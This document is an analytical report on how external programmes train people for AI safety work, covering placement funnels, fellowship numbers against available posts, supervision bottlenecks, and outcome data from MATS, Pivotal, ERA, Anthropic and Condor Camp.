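# Building local capacity for AI safety work through external training programmes

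## What training is meant to produce and how to count it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. Some of its work has to be repeated for every new model and every new failure. A safety function is a recurring task of this kind that reduces risk from AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science for policymakers, defines several. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential effects. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system complies with the standards that apply to it. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which a system failed or was misused. Research and the enforcement of rules are also safety functions.

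Charities, foundations, AI laboratories and foreign governments pay to train people in many countries for AI safety work. These organisations are external trainers, meaning that other organisations will have to employ the people they train. Most of the difficulties in judging their success come from this. A hospital that trains nurses, by contrast, can employ them on its own wards.

External trainers offer courses, camps and research fellowships. Courses teach concepts and basic methods over several weeks, often online and part-time. Camps teach similar material in person over a few days or weeks, and participants leave with some knowledge, contacts and encouragement to enter the field. Courses and camps usually prepare people for the next programme rather than qualify them for a safety function. Research fellowships are selective programmes in which fellows do research under a mentor for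 several months, often as a route to a job. They prepare people for research and for evaluating models.

Secondment places the trainee inside a ministry, a regulator or an AI safety institute (a public body that evaluates advanced AI systems and advises government) for a fixed period. It suits audit, enforcement and incident investigation, because these depend on powers, files and procedures that exist only inside the institution. Training of trainers prepares graduates to run courses in their home countries. Such teaching is a form of field-building (enlarging a field by recruiting, training, advising and connecting people) rather than a safety function, and it reduces risk only if the people eventually taught do safety work.

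### From applicant to lasting use

An applicant has to pass seven steps before a programme has produced anything durable. The table follows an invented cohort of 100 through them.

| Step | What has to happen | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | The trainer admits the applicant | – | 100 |
| Finished | The trainee completes the programme | 0.9 | 90 |
| Competent | The graduate can do the work to an employer's standard | 1.0 | 90 |
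| Offered a post | An employer offers a paid safety post | 0.3 | 27 |
| Took it | The graduate accepts | 0.8 | about 22 |
| Given safety work | The employer assigns a safety function, not other duties | 1.0 | about 22 |
| Stayed | The graduate is still in such a role at a stated later date | 0.7 | about 15 |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7, or roughly 0.15. Two other steps are set at 1.0, which is generous, to keep the arithmetic short. If instead a fifth of the finishers could not do the work and a fifth of those hired were given other duties, fewer than ten of every 100 people would remain.

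A programme can report 90% completion, 80% acceptance of offers and 70% retention and still lose 85 of every 100 people who start, if employers make offers to only 30% of finishers. If everyone finished, the cohort would end with 17 people instead of 15, whereas raising the offer rate to 60% would leave it with 30. Trainers tend to focus on completion and the quality of teaching because they control those, but in a cohort like this one, improving them further would add few people.

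An operational role is a paid post whose holder performs a safety function. Only these roles count as placements, so further courses and unpaid projects are excluded. The placement rate is the share of those trained who enter an operational role within a stated time. Here it is about 22 of 90 finishers, or 24%. The rate means little without its denominator, since the same 22 people are about 80% of the 27 who received offers.

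Retention is the share of those placed who are still in such a role after a stated time, but the measure must also specify whether they need to be in the same post, the same country or the same field. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how large technology companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better resources, which makes it hard for organisations elsewhere to keep local talent. A graduate who moves from Lagos to a laboratory in London has stayed in the field but left the country. A funder who cares about global risk may count her as a success, but a programme that promised local capacity should not, and neither will the regulator in Lagos that had hoped to hire her.

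### The limit on posts

The multiplication above treats the 0.3 as if it described the graduates: train them better, or choose them better, and the share rises. It may instead describe the labour market. Employers cannot hire more people than they have posts for, and they cannot hire people who do not exist, so

hires = min(qualified people, posts).

Suppose the 27 offers in the invented cohort came from the only 27 posts available. If the cohort doubles to 200 and the completion rate stays the same, 180 people finish, but the share of them with an offer falls from 30% to 15% because there are still only 27 posts. Employers hire about 22 people from either cohort if they leave refused posts empty, or 27 if they go down their lists until every post is full. In both cases, training the second hundred people costs money without increasing the number hired.

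With 200 posts and 90 qualified people, the advice would reverse, because employers would need a larger cohort. Whether to train more people therefore depends on which of the two numbers is smaller. A trainer cannot learn this from its own course records, so it has to ask about absorption capacity, meaning how many newly trained people employers can pay, supervise and give suitable work. Money alone does not create a post if no senior person has time to supervise the new employee. Research fellowships face the same shortage of supervisors.

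The number of posts is not fixed. Graduates may start organisations, persuade a ministry to open a unit, or work remotely for an employer abroad, and a donor may pay the first two years of a salary. Even where the number of posts stays the same, a larger pool of candidates may let employers choose better ones. Claims about new posts or better hires need their own evidence, such as a count of posts that would not exist if the graduates had not created them, because the number of people trained measures neither.

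### What trainees learned and whether they use it

Evaluators of training often sort their evidence into four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick set out in articles in 1959. *Reaction* is what trainees thought of the training. *Learning* is the knowledge or skill they gained from it. *Behaviour* is what they do differently at work. *Results* are the effects of those changes, which for a safety programme means some reduction in risk.

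A trainer can collect evidence on reaction and learning before the course ends. *AI Technicians* (2025) describes a full-time occupational course in AI with 15 to 25 learners a year. The instructors measured learning by comparing trainees' knowledge scores, and their confidence in their own ability, before and after the course. The content kept changing, so one run is not directly comparable with the next. Behaviour is harder to observe. An employer that trains its own staff can watch them at work a month later, but an external trainer first has to find its graduates, and some of them will not have jobs where it could observe them.

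For decades, psychologists have studied how learning carries over into behaviour, which they call "transfer of training". Researchers still use the framework from Baldwin and Ford's (1988) review, in which trainees must generalise what they learned to the job and maintain it over time. Whether they do so depends on the trainee, the design of the training, and the work environment, which includes support from supervisors and peers and the opportunity to use the new skill.

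*The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which the effects of training shrank substantially between tests of learning and measures of behaviour at work. The paper also repeats a 1982 estimate that only 10% of spending on training transfers to the job, but that figure deserves no weight. *Separating Transfer-of-Training Fact from Fiction* (2013), a practitioner's blog post, calls it bogus and credits two researchers, Fitzpatrick and Thalheimer, with tracing it to an article by Georgenson, who did not mean to mislead anyone. Ford, of the 1988 review, has also turned against the figure. His list of publications at Michigan State University includes a 2011 article that calls it "the ten percent delusion".

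On what helps, the evidence is better, though uneven. The meta-analysis by Blume and colleagues, *Transfer of Training* (2009), pooled 89 studies and complained of inconsistent measurement across them. Grossman and Salas draw on it and on an earlier one for a set of correlations with transfer, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

- 0.43 for the trainee's cognitive ability;
- 0.37 for "transfer climate", meaning whether the cues and consequences at a workplace encourage people to use a new skill;
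- 0.31 for support from a supervisor;
- 0.14 for support from peers.

The last two are based on small samples, so the difference between them may not be real. QIC-WD, an American centre for the child-welfare workforce, adds coaching, feedback and fear of a supervisor's sanctions to the list of things that improve transfer, and several of these depend on the trainee having a supervisor.

For external trainers, the most important barrier to transfer is limited opportunity to perform the skills on the job. In one study that Grossman and Salas review, it was the strongest barrier, and in another, trainees themselves rated it the biggest obstacle. The trainees in this literature mostly had jobs to go back to, but a graduate of an AI safety course who has no safety post has no opportunity to use the skills on the job.

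A delay between training and first use makes the problem worse, and Grossman and Salas advise keeping it as short as possible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning on the Job* cites Salas on a meta-analysis in which trainees had lost over 90% of what they learned after a year. That percentage is third-hand and, given what became of the 10% figure, calls for some caution. Still, unused skills plausibly fade, and the suggested remedies are frequent practice and refresher courses. A person who finishes a fellowship in June and finds a post the following summer may no longer have the skills the trainer certified.

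### Four faults in programme figures

There is little independent evidence on this sort of training. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, found "limited evidence on outcomes of digital skills training" and judged that the impact of AI training programmes in low- and middle-income countries "remains unclear". Technology companies had increasingly funded such programmes across Africa, Latin America and Asia, but there was no evidence that the programmes helped these regions produce significant AI models. The finding concerns skills for AI research and development, so it applies to safety training only by analogy.

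The 2026 edition does not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its contents list has no section on the global divide in AI research, where the earlier finding appeared. On related questions, they report that studies of retraining for displaced workers "show mixed results" and that there is little concrete evidence on most measures for making societies resilient to AI, including education.

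That leaves the figures programmes collect about themselves. Some educational programmes in related fields have published enough detail to show how such figures go wrong.

A low response rate can leave the share of alumni who stay in a field very uncertain. *USEQIP* (2026) reviews 17 years of an undergraduate summer school in quantum information science. The organisers surveyed all 198 alumni from 2018 to 2025, and 36 answered. Of the 33 who had finished their first degrees, 18 (55%) were still in the field. Counting the 162 who did not answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 9%, if they had all graduated and left the field, to about 92%, if they had all graduated and stayed. People who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the lower half of that range deserves more attention than someone who saw only the 55% figure would give it.

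A tracer study finds out where a programme's graduates work some time after it ended. Programmes for field epidemiologists have long used the method, and it need not rely on replies from graduates. The summer school's organisers also searched for alumni online, and *The DataSquad Experiment* (2025), on a work-study programme for students of data and computer science, describes gathering the current jobs of 104 alumni from public LinkedIn profiles. A profile gives a job title, but it will rarely show whether an "AI policy adviser" works on safety or on procurement.

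**Self-report.** *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) lists self-reported gains in confidence among 12 faculty members and 7 interns in a pilot of mentored projects at a university. Confidence is useful, but the pilot did not test competence. The paper acknowledges that the sample was small and self-selected and that the survey does not establish causal effects. It is just as hard for people to judge what a programme did for their careers, because they cannot see the path they would have taken without it. In the quantum survey, 21 of 26 respondents said the school had influenced their path "a great deal".

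**Loose definitions.** The same quantum survey had a category for "quantum-adjacent" work or study, which 9 of the 33 alumni chose. Including them raises the 55% to 82%, but the alumni decided for themselves what counted as adjacent. "Working in AI safety" is at least as loose a term. It can cover an evaluator at a public institute, a doctoral student, a fellow on a second fellowship, a volunteer on an unpaid project and an organiser of the next training course, though only the evaluator clearly holds an operational role. Under a loose definition, two programmes could each send all their graduates to the other and both report perfect records, even if no one did any safety work.

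**There is no comparison group.** Selective programmes admit able and motivated people, and ability is among the stronger predictors of transfer, so many of them would have done well anyway. A funder is paying for the counterfactual effect, the difference between what graduates did and what they would have done without the programme. Suppose that 22 of 100 admitted applicants find safety posts, and so do 15 of 100 equally able applicants whom the trainer turned away. The programme then accounts for at most seven of the 22 posts. A trainer with more good applicants than places could make a fair comparison by drawing lots among the borderline applicants and tracking both those admitted and those turned away.

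When posts are scarce, even a comparison between applicants admitted and rejected by lottery overstates the programme's effect. The two groups in the example hold 37 posts between them. If employers had only those 37 to fill, and would otherwise have filled them about equally from both groups, the training moved three or four posts from rejected applicants to admitted ones. The total would have been 37 without the training, and the only possible gain is that better-prepared people now hold a few of the posts.

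## Research fellowships: more graduates than supervisors

Many local programmes send their best graduates on to research fellowships in Berkeley, London and Cambridge and rely on the fellowships to lead to jobs. The graduates compete with applicants from everywhere else, first for a fellowship and then for a job.

MATS, a nonprofit whose name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, runs the best documented of these fellowships. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and took place in Berkeley, London or online, depending on the mentor. MATS paid each fellow a $15,000 stipend, covered housing, meals and travel, and provided $12,000 for computing. The mentors are researchers at AI laboratories such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at Britain's AI Security Institute and at nonprofits. Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps keep the project on track. In autumn 2026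 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

Admission has become much harder. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) traces the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest on research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Of the 804 who reached the mentors, 519 reached a work test or an interview, and mentors ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those, or 5.7% of all applicants. It had no places for the other 63 and put them on a waiting list. The programme has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows.

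Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), the blogger yeedrag reports spending 22 hours on one MATS application, 13 of them on the sections for individual mentors, and receiving no offer. Successful applicants are not beginners. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person on a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent, though employers call these people "junior".

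Pivotal, in London, runs a similar nine-week programme for about 25 fellows at a time. It typically accepts around 3% of applicants. Each fellow meets weekly with a mentor and gets further weekly support from a research manager, and strong projects can receive up to six more months of funding. ERA, in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 fellows since 2022.

Unlike these programmes, Anthropic's fellowship trains people whom the company can then hire. Fellows spend four months on questions that the company's researchers propose. Anthropic is no longer an external trainer for those it hires, and it controls both the number of job offers and the quality of the teaching.

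### How many fellows there are for each new post

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Her review draws on everything she could find about hiring in the field from roughly the past three years. She had been in the field for four months when she published it, and she warns that most of it relies on material from MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd.

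Whether 2,000 is a lot depends on how many people the field employs. Żurek would like someone to publish a reliable count for 2026. The best available substitute is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. For each organisation, the author made an intuitive guess after looking at the staff page, LinkedIn and published output. A commenter pointed out that the new edition had raised the figures for earlier years, which would happen if each edition missed people whom the next one found. The commenter calculated that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. The author attributed the revisions partly to a change in the model and partly to including more organisations.

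The number of fellows also needs correcting, because it counts completed fellowships and one person can complete several. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best data on this. Clay reviewed 647 profiles of people who had taken part in nine "late-stage" fellowships (ones he thought could lead directly to a job), including MATS, Pivotal and ERA. Of these people, 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, 11.1% did another afterwards, and 21.5% did at least one of the two.

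Someone who takes two fellowships finishes twice but leaves the fellowship system only once, so one should subtract the 11.1% of completions that led to another fellowship. Subtracting 21.5% would remove such people altogether. The 11.1% correction leaves between about 1,780 and 2,220 people entering the job market in 2026.

The true repeat rate is probably higher. Clay's profiles include current participants, who could not yet have taken another fellowship, and he expects people to leave less competitive programmes off LinkedIn. The rate also varies by programme, with 6.9% of MATS fellows taking another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20.2% of ERA fellows. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher with a doctorate who had already completed two technical fellowships, including MATS. If a fifth of all fellows went on to another programme, 1,600 to 2,000 people would still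 leave the system in a year.

The table compares the 1,780 to 2,220 with the number of posts the field might add in a year, under three assumptions. The first row applies the growth rates in the headcount analysis, 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the others. The second uses the faster growth implied by the rise from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, although part of that rise comes from better counting. The third also doubles the headcount, in case the commenter is right.

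| Assumption | People employed | Growth per year | New posts per year | Finishing fellows per new post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published count and growth rates | 1,100 | 21% and 30% | about 280 | 6 to 8 |
| Faster growth | 1,100 | 40% | 440 | 4 to 5 |
| Faster growth, count doubled | 2,200 | 40% | 880 | 2 to 2.5 |

These ratios are rough. The table omits vacancies created when people leave their jobs, and some fellows return to a degree and do not need a post that year. But many new posts go to people who never took a fellowship, and many are unsuitable for someone who has just finished one. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and leaves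 out jobs that employers fill through their networks. Even in the table's most favourable row, there are two fellows for each new post of any kind, including senior ones.

### What the 80% figures measure

The outcomes that fellowships report look surprisingly good given these numbers. MATS states that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 are working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Clay's figure for his nine fellowships combined is about 80%.

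Clay calls his figure "directional", meaning it is probably in the right region but nobody should treat it as a finding. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and relying partly on his own judgement. When readers asked how he had defined working in AI safety, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His profiles cover only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to mention it. About a third of the profiles belong to MATS fellows, so his 80% is not a fully independent check on the figure from MATS.

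Eighty per cent of the 647 people trained by the nine programmes is about 520, nearly half of the estimated 1,100 people who work in the whole field. Nine young programmes could conceivably have trained that many of them, but it is more likely that the headcount is too low, or that Clay's "working in AI safety" includes people without the kind of job the headcount covers. These may well be people on further fellowships or funded extensions. Fellows on an extension work on AI safety but do not hold an operational role, and about 90% of those who sought an extension in Pivotal's last cohort got one.

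Żurek doubts that the true share across all late-stage fellowships is much above 80%, and sees several reasons why it might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. An older MATS survey supports her caution. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors judged that 41% of the scholars they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. The mentors may have been too pessimistic, and scholars can find work later or start something of their own. But MATS's 80% describes where older alumni are now, which can differ a great deal from the share who find work within a year.

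MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and warned that the 123 respondents lean towards the engaged and successful (MATS, 2026). The table in its analysis shows between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives "50–80%+". Neither figure is much use as a placement rate until someone reconciles the two.

Anthropic's figure is lower and easier to interpret. The company reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it to work full-time on AI safety. The programme has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic says many other fellows went on to safety work elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. The 35% includes only full-time safety jobs at Anthropic, so it is a lower limit on the placement rate. The 80% figures include anyone who seems to be in the field, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's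 and can't be used to rank MATS above it.

Other fellowships publish the names of employers but no rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* highlights 27 people out of more than 200. It lists one of them under the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile on the same page lists her employer as Microsoft. Pivotal's list of destinations for its 129 alumni includes Anthropic's fellowship, which is another training programme.

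None of this shows how many alumni would have found safety work anyway, which Clay lists among the questions his data cannot yet answer. The MATS survey gives a hint of how the programme helps. Thirty-two respondents mentioned greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Connections and references help a particular person get a job, but they seldom increase the number of jobs.

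### Why employers pass over junior researchers

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS to learn what kinds of people the field needed, what constrained hiring and which skills were missing. MATS chose the organisations, most of them technical, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. MATS explains in four steps why junior researchers wait.

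There are few senior researchers, and each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. An organisation that grows faster than its senior staff will therefore have people whom nobody is guiding. Employers respond by looking for candidates who need little guidance, in practice experienced researchers who can choose their own problems. The juniors, including many who have completed a fellowship, take another fellowship or keep applying. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* was written by someone who spent about seven months mainly on applications and concluded that "entry-level" jobs were practically closed to entry-level people.

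Suppose a laboratory has ten senior researchers, each of whom can supervise two juniors, and a junior needs three years to become independent. The laboratory can hold 20 juniors, and about seven become independent each year, so it can take about seven new ones a year, however many fellows apply. Hiring another senior researcher would add two places, but if she came from a similar laboratory, that laboratory would lose two.

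Getting more supervisors requires training juniors. If half of the seven who become independent each year each supervised two juniors, the laboratory would gain about seven more places annually. But the laboratory spends three years supervising each junior, and a competitor may then hire them. Each employer would therefore prefer that others do the training. When all of them hire only researchers who are already independent, the field stops producing new ones, and the shortage that led to the policy gets worse.

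Scarce supervision also makes employers want a reference from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, because a bad hire takes up time that senior researchers do not have. Academic references carry little weight, since professors seem to describe all their students as brilliant. Trusted references are therefore an important part of what fellowships offer. Someone who has trained in Manila or Nairobi may have done excellent work that no one known to a hiring manager in Berkeley has seen. Three months with a well-known mentor can provide a reference the manager trusts, though it also gives the person a reason to leave home permanently.

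Employers hiring for governance jobs wanted direct experience of government, which research fellowships seldom provide. Żurek adds that these jobs often require people to be in Washington or Brussels, and that some require citizenship or a security clearance. Foreign fellows may therefore be legally ineligible for some of these jobs, however skilled they are.

### Six remedies, and what they would fix

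The people whom MATS interviewed proposed six changes to the way that programmes prepare candidates:

- longer periods of observation, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision;
- four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would let employers assess four to five times as many people;
- a standard evaluation from the mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence;
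- practice on large shared codebases like the ones that companies use;
- placements inside real policy processes, for example in a congressional office or a government agency;
- a broader grounding in AI safety strategy, from forecasting to the economics of computing.

MATS acknowledges that the first two conflict. They serve different purposes, since a long observation helps a fellow develop and a short trial helps an employer choose whom to hire.

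The first three give employers better information but don't add supervisors. Whether they would increase hiring depends on why posts are empty. If an employer leaves a post vacant because it can't tell which of 50 applicants would work independently, it can fill the post with the help of a good evaluation from a mentor. If it has no senior researcher with time to supervise, the same evaluation only changes which applicant it would have picked. The next two could create hires by making more people able to work independently, in company engineering or in government. None of the six directly pays for supervision, although MATS concludes that the field should develop people who can eventually mentor others.

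### Rival explanations

The interviewees' account is plausible, but the sources that support it overlap heavily. Żurek's review relies on MATS, and so does 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which reports a conversation with Kidd. MATS runs a fellowship and the hiring managers are explaining their own decisions, so both have some reason to prefer an explanation that places the shortage elsewhere. At least four other explanations are worth considering.

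The fellowships may be choosing the wrong people. MATS (2026) examined its own admissions and found that scores on an online coding test predicted who got in, but their correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows was about zero across three cohorts. The test's AUC for admission, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, was between 0.70 and 0.78, where 0.5 would be luck.

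Other parts of the application predicted the ratings little better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) used all its data on applicants to predict the ratings, and accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive cohorts. Each regression included only 55 to 67 people, so some of the explained variation will be due to chance.

These results understate how well selection works, because only admitted applicants have ratings, and nearly all of them did well in the application. A test can separate strong applicants from weak ones and still fail to rank the strong ones, much as height hardly predicts performance among professional basketball players. The MATS analysis similarly concludes that its scoring system as a whole works for screening out the weakest applicants. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts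 before summer 2026, so changes to the admissions process had no visible effect on quality as mentors rate it.

The field surely loses some good researchers because selection is noisy. But noisy selection can by itself explain why fellows later have trouble finding work only if many of them are not good enough to hire. The mentors' 41% from 2023–24 gives that idea some support, as does Żurek's observation that many fellowships leave places unfilled while rejecting almost everyone who applies. If mentors' time were the only limit, the programmes would fill every place, so either the applicants fall short or the programmes set the bar too high.

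A second possibility is that the field lacks research managers more than it lacks senior researchers. 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck and notes that good managers need not be great researchers, since project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Pivotal was advertising for research managers alongside its 2026 fellowship. This explanation is close to the one from the interviews, but it suggests a cheaper solution, because managers can come from other industries. How much they would help is uncertain. Mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort reported that research management had let them accomplish a median of 10% more and saved them a median of four hours. If supervision capacity also rose by 10%, the hypothetical laboratory could hold 22 juniors instead of 20. Managers inside an employer may help more, since they would work with the same people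 for years, but the MATS figures are the only measurement available and are self-reported.

The supply of mentors also depends on how selective programmes are. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, so it turns away researchers who are willing to supervise. It may well be right to do so, as a poor mentor can waste a fellow's three months. Good supervisors may also be short of time, since in an earlier cohort with 80 places, some approved mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them.

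Headcount rules are a third explanation. According to the same 23 interviews, some larger, well-established organisations had the capacity to take on more people but could not, because their internal allocation of posts did not allow it. More supervisors would not increase hiring at those employers. MATS presents them as exceptions and gives no number, but large organisations account for many jobs, so a few exceptions could matter quite a lot.

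Finally, employers may be too cautious. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 leaders and recruiters already in it. Interviewees described organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire, and an eight-stage hiring process that lasted eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance, yet posts across the field stayed open for months.

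These candidates had 15 years of experience on average and presumably needed less supervision than new graduates, so their difficulty getting hired suggests that a lack of supervision is not the whole problem. However, most came from policy, operations, law or communications and were not applying to do technical research, so their experience is only partly relevant to junior researchers. Some employers also reported that people with impressive CVs did badly in work trials, which would give employers a reason to be cautious.

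A shortage of supervisors remains the best explanation for why graduates wait for jobs in technical research, because advertised jobs skew senior and fellowships need nearly one mentor per fellow. It probably does not explain all of the waiting, and nobody has counted how many posts stay empty for each reason. Employers could do this fairly easily by recording, for every junior role they considered but did not open, whether they lacked money, permission, a supervisor or a candidate they trusted.

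### Automation and the junior researcher

The remedies above assume that employers want juniors but cannot handle them. AI may weaken that assumption. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards AI agents that write entire software features by themselves. Interviewees reported that these tools help senior engineers more than beginners. Senior engineers notice and correct the AI's bad designs, whereas juniors tend to accept them, and someone later has to rewrite the code.

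The organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior staff to carry out technical work and more people who can pick research directions and judge AI-generated work. MATS calls researchers who quickly run experiments on someone else's agenda "Iterators", and those who create new lines of research "Connectors". Employers currently prefer Iterators, but most of the technical organisations interviewed thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experiments. A fellow who spends 12 weeks on a mentor's project mainly practises the Iterator's job.

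The shortage of supervisors could speed up this shift, because AI agents and junior researchers need the same people to check their work. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for checking, a junior needs five of them, and an agent running similar experiments needs two. The senior researcher can then direct two juniors or five agents. A junior's one advantage here is that she may be able to supervise others in three years, but that benefit comes late and may go to another employer.

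Automation could also help juniors. If an AI system answers the routine questions that a junior would otherwise take to her supervisor, she might need two hours of supervision a week instead of five, and the laboratory could train more people. Faster experiments also produce more results for someone to verify. 80,000 Hours expects experienced managers who can oversee AI output and train others to use the tools to benefit, and the interviewees seem to agree. These are expectations, though, and MATS has not systematically checked the accuracy of its previous report on hiring needs, from 2024. Teichman's conclusions come from a period when employers still preferred to hire Iterators.

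The timing is awkward for local programmes. A student who takes an introductory course in 2026 might reach a fellowship in 2027 and look for a job in 2028, when employers expect to need fewer people at her level. She would also have had less chance than earlier juniors to learn research judgement, because people usually learn it by running experiments that AI agents will be running by then.

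## Condor Camp in Brazil and South Africa

Condor Camp introduced talented university students to AI safety over about a week and encouraged them to pursue careers in it. Its organiser, the Condor Initiative ("Condor"), ran three camps for Brazilians and then one in South Africa in November 2024. Condor looked for students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear way into it. It tried to select newcomers so that its counterfactual effect would be larger.

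The third camp for Brazilians took place in Mexico City in February 2024. According to *Condor Camp*, a news item from FGV, a university in Rio de Janeiro, seven of the 17 places went to students at FGV's School of Applied Mathematics. Participants attended workshops, career panels, office hours, and lectures on governance and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). They also drafted projects to finish at home. Two people from earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator.

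Condor wanted its South African participants to apply for relevant opportunities within 6 to 12 months, and it asked a local group, AIS Cape Town, to support them until then. The opportunities Condor mentions are mostly with organisations abroad. One is the Global AI Safety Fellowship, whose partners include a centre at Berkeley, the Mila institute in Quebec and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Impact Academy's *Call for Grant Applications*.

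Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, granted Condor $301,197 in June 2023 and another $652,465 later. Both grants were for bringing Brazilian students together to discuss existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), a broader subject than AI safety.

### What the Brazilian alumni did next

Condor Camp followed up with the third cohort after six months and the second after twelve, and 70% responded. In its funding request for the South African camp, it reported that 4% of alumni were in AI safety positions, 23% were doing AI safety research and 25% were working on community building.

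Condor doesn't say how many people these percentages represent, but they probably cover all three camps. It mentions two positions, a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a fellow at SPAR. If these are different people and they make up 4%, there must be at least 45 alumni, and three camps of 17 would have had 51. That would mean two people in positions, about 12 in research and about 13 in community building.

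Even a count of two positions may be too high. Kairos, which runs SPAR, describes it as a part-time, remote research fellowship, so its fellows are still in training. The research assistant is then the only example who clearly holds an operational role, which would make the placement rate perhaps 1 in 50. The 23% in research is also hard to interpret. Condor's examples are work on replicability and on applying optimal control theory to AI safety, and Condor doesn't say whether anyone was paid for this work.

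Undergraduates can rarely take a full-time job within a year, so it would be unfair to write off the camps on this basis. impactRIO, a student group in Rio that Condor supported, gives some idea of their age. According to *1 year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group in Brazil*, 26 people had completed at least one of its courses, and the vast majority were in their second year of university. Many students like these would still have been studying when Condor surveyed them. A follow-up three or four years after the camp would provide much better evidence about jobs.

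At its latest camp only, Condor also asked participants how likely they would have been to achieve similar outcomes without the camp, and 82% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (14 people, if all 17 answered). Condor deliberately chose newcomers, so it is quite believable that many of them would not have become involved in AI safety so soon. But most of the outcomes were a new interest, a research project or a student group, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the camp helped anyone get a job.

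In the follow-up survey, 76% of all respondents and 90% of those from the latest cohort agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety. If similar numbers responded from each cohort, only about 62% of respondents from the older one agreed. Condor may have improved the camp, or people may credit it less after a year than after six months. Each cohort was surveyed only once, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

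### What the South African camp cost and where its participants applied

The South African camp had 24 participants. Condor Camp reports spending a total of $61,004, or $2,542 per participant, but the items it lists add up to $66,436, or $2,768 per participant. More than half of the money went on the venue and catering, and about $11,000 went on travel. Neither total appears to include salaries for Condor's permanent staff, so the full cost was probably higher.

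Running the camp cost no less than planned, although Condor describes the costs as "significantly lower". The original budget had about $61,700 for running the camp, $8,000 for grants to participants' projects afterwards and $6,000 in reserve. Condor spent roughly $61,700, or somewhat more if the itemised list is right, and the list contains no project grants.

This is still cheap for the field. MATS provides each fellow with $27,000 in stipend and computing alone, about ten times as much. Whether a camp is good value depends on how many of its participants progress further in AI safety.

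Carmen Csilla Medina, Condor's director, published the results as percentages. With 24 participants they come to very few people:

- 33%, or eight people, applied to what she calls entry-level positions, and all eight passed the initial screening;
- 8%, or two people, advanced to later stages;
- 25%, or six people, were building up AI safety locally, four of them at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch;
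- 8%, or two people, worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the group in Cape Town.

These groups may overlap. Medina's examples of entry-level positions are the fellowships at Impact Academy and Anthropic, so at least some of the eight were applying for further training. She doesn't report any offers.

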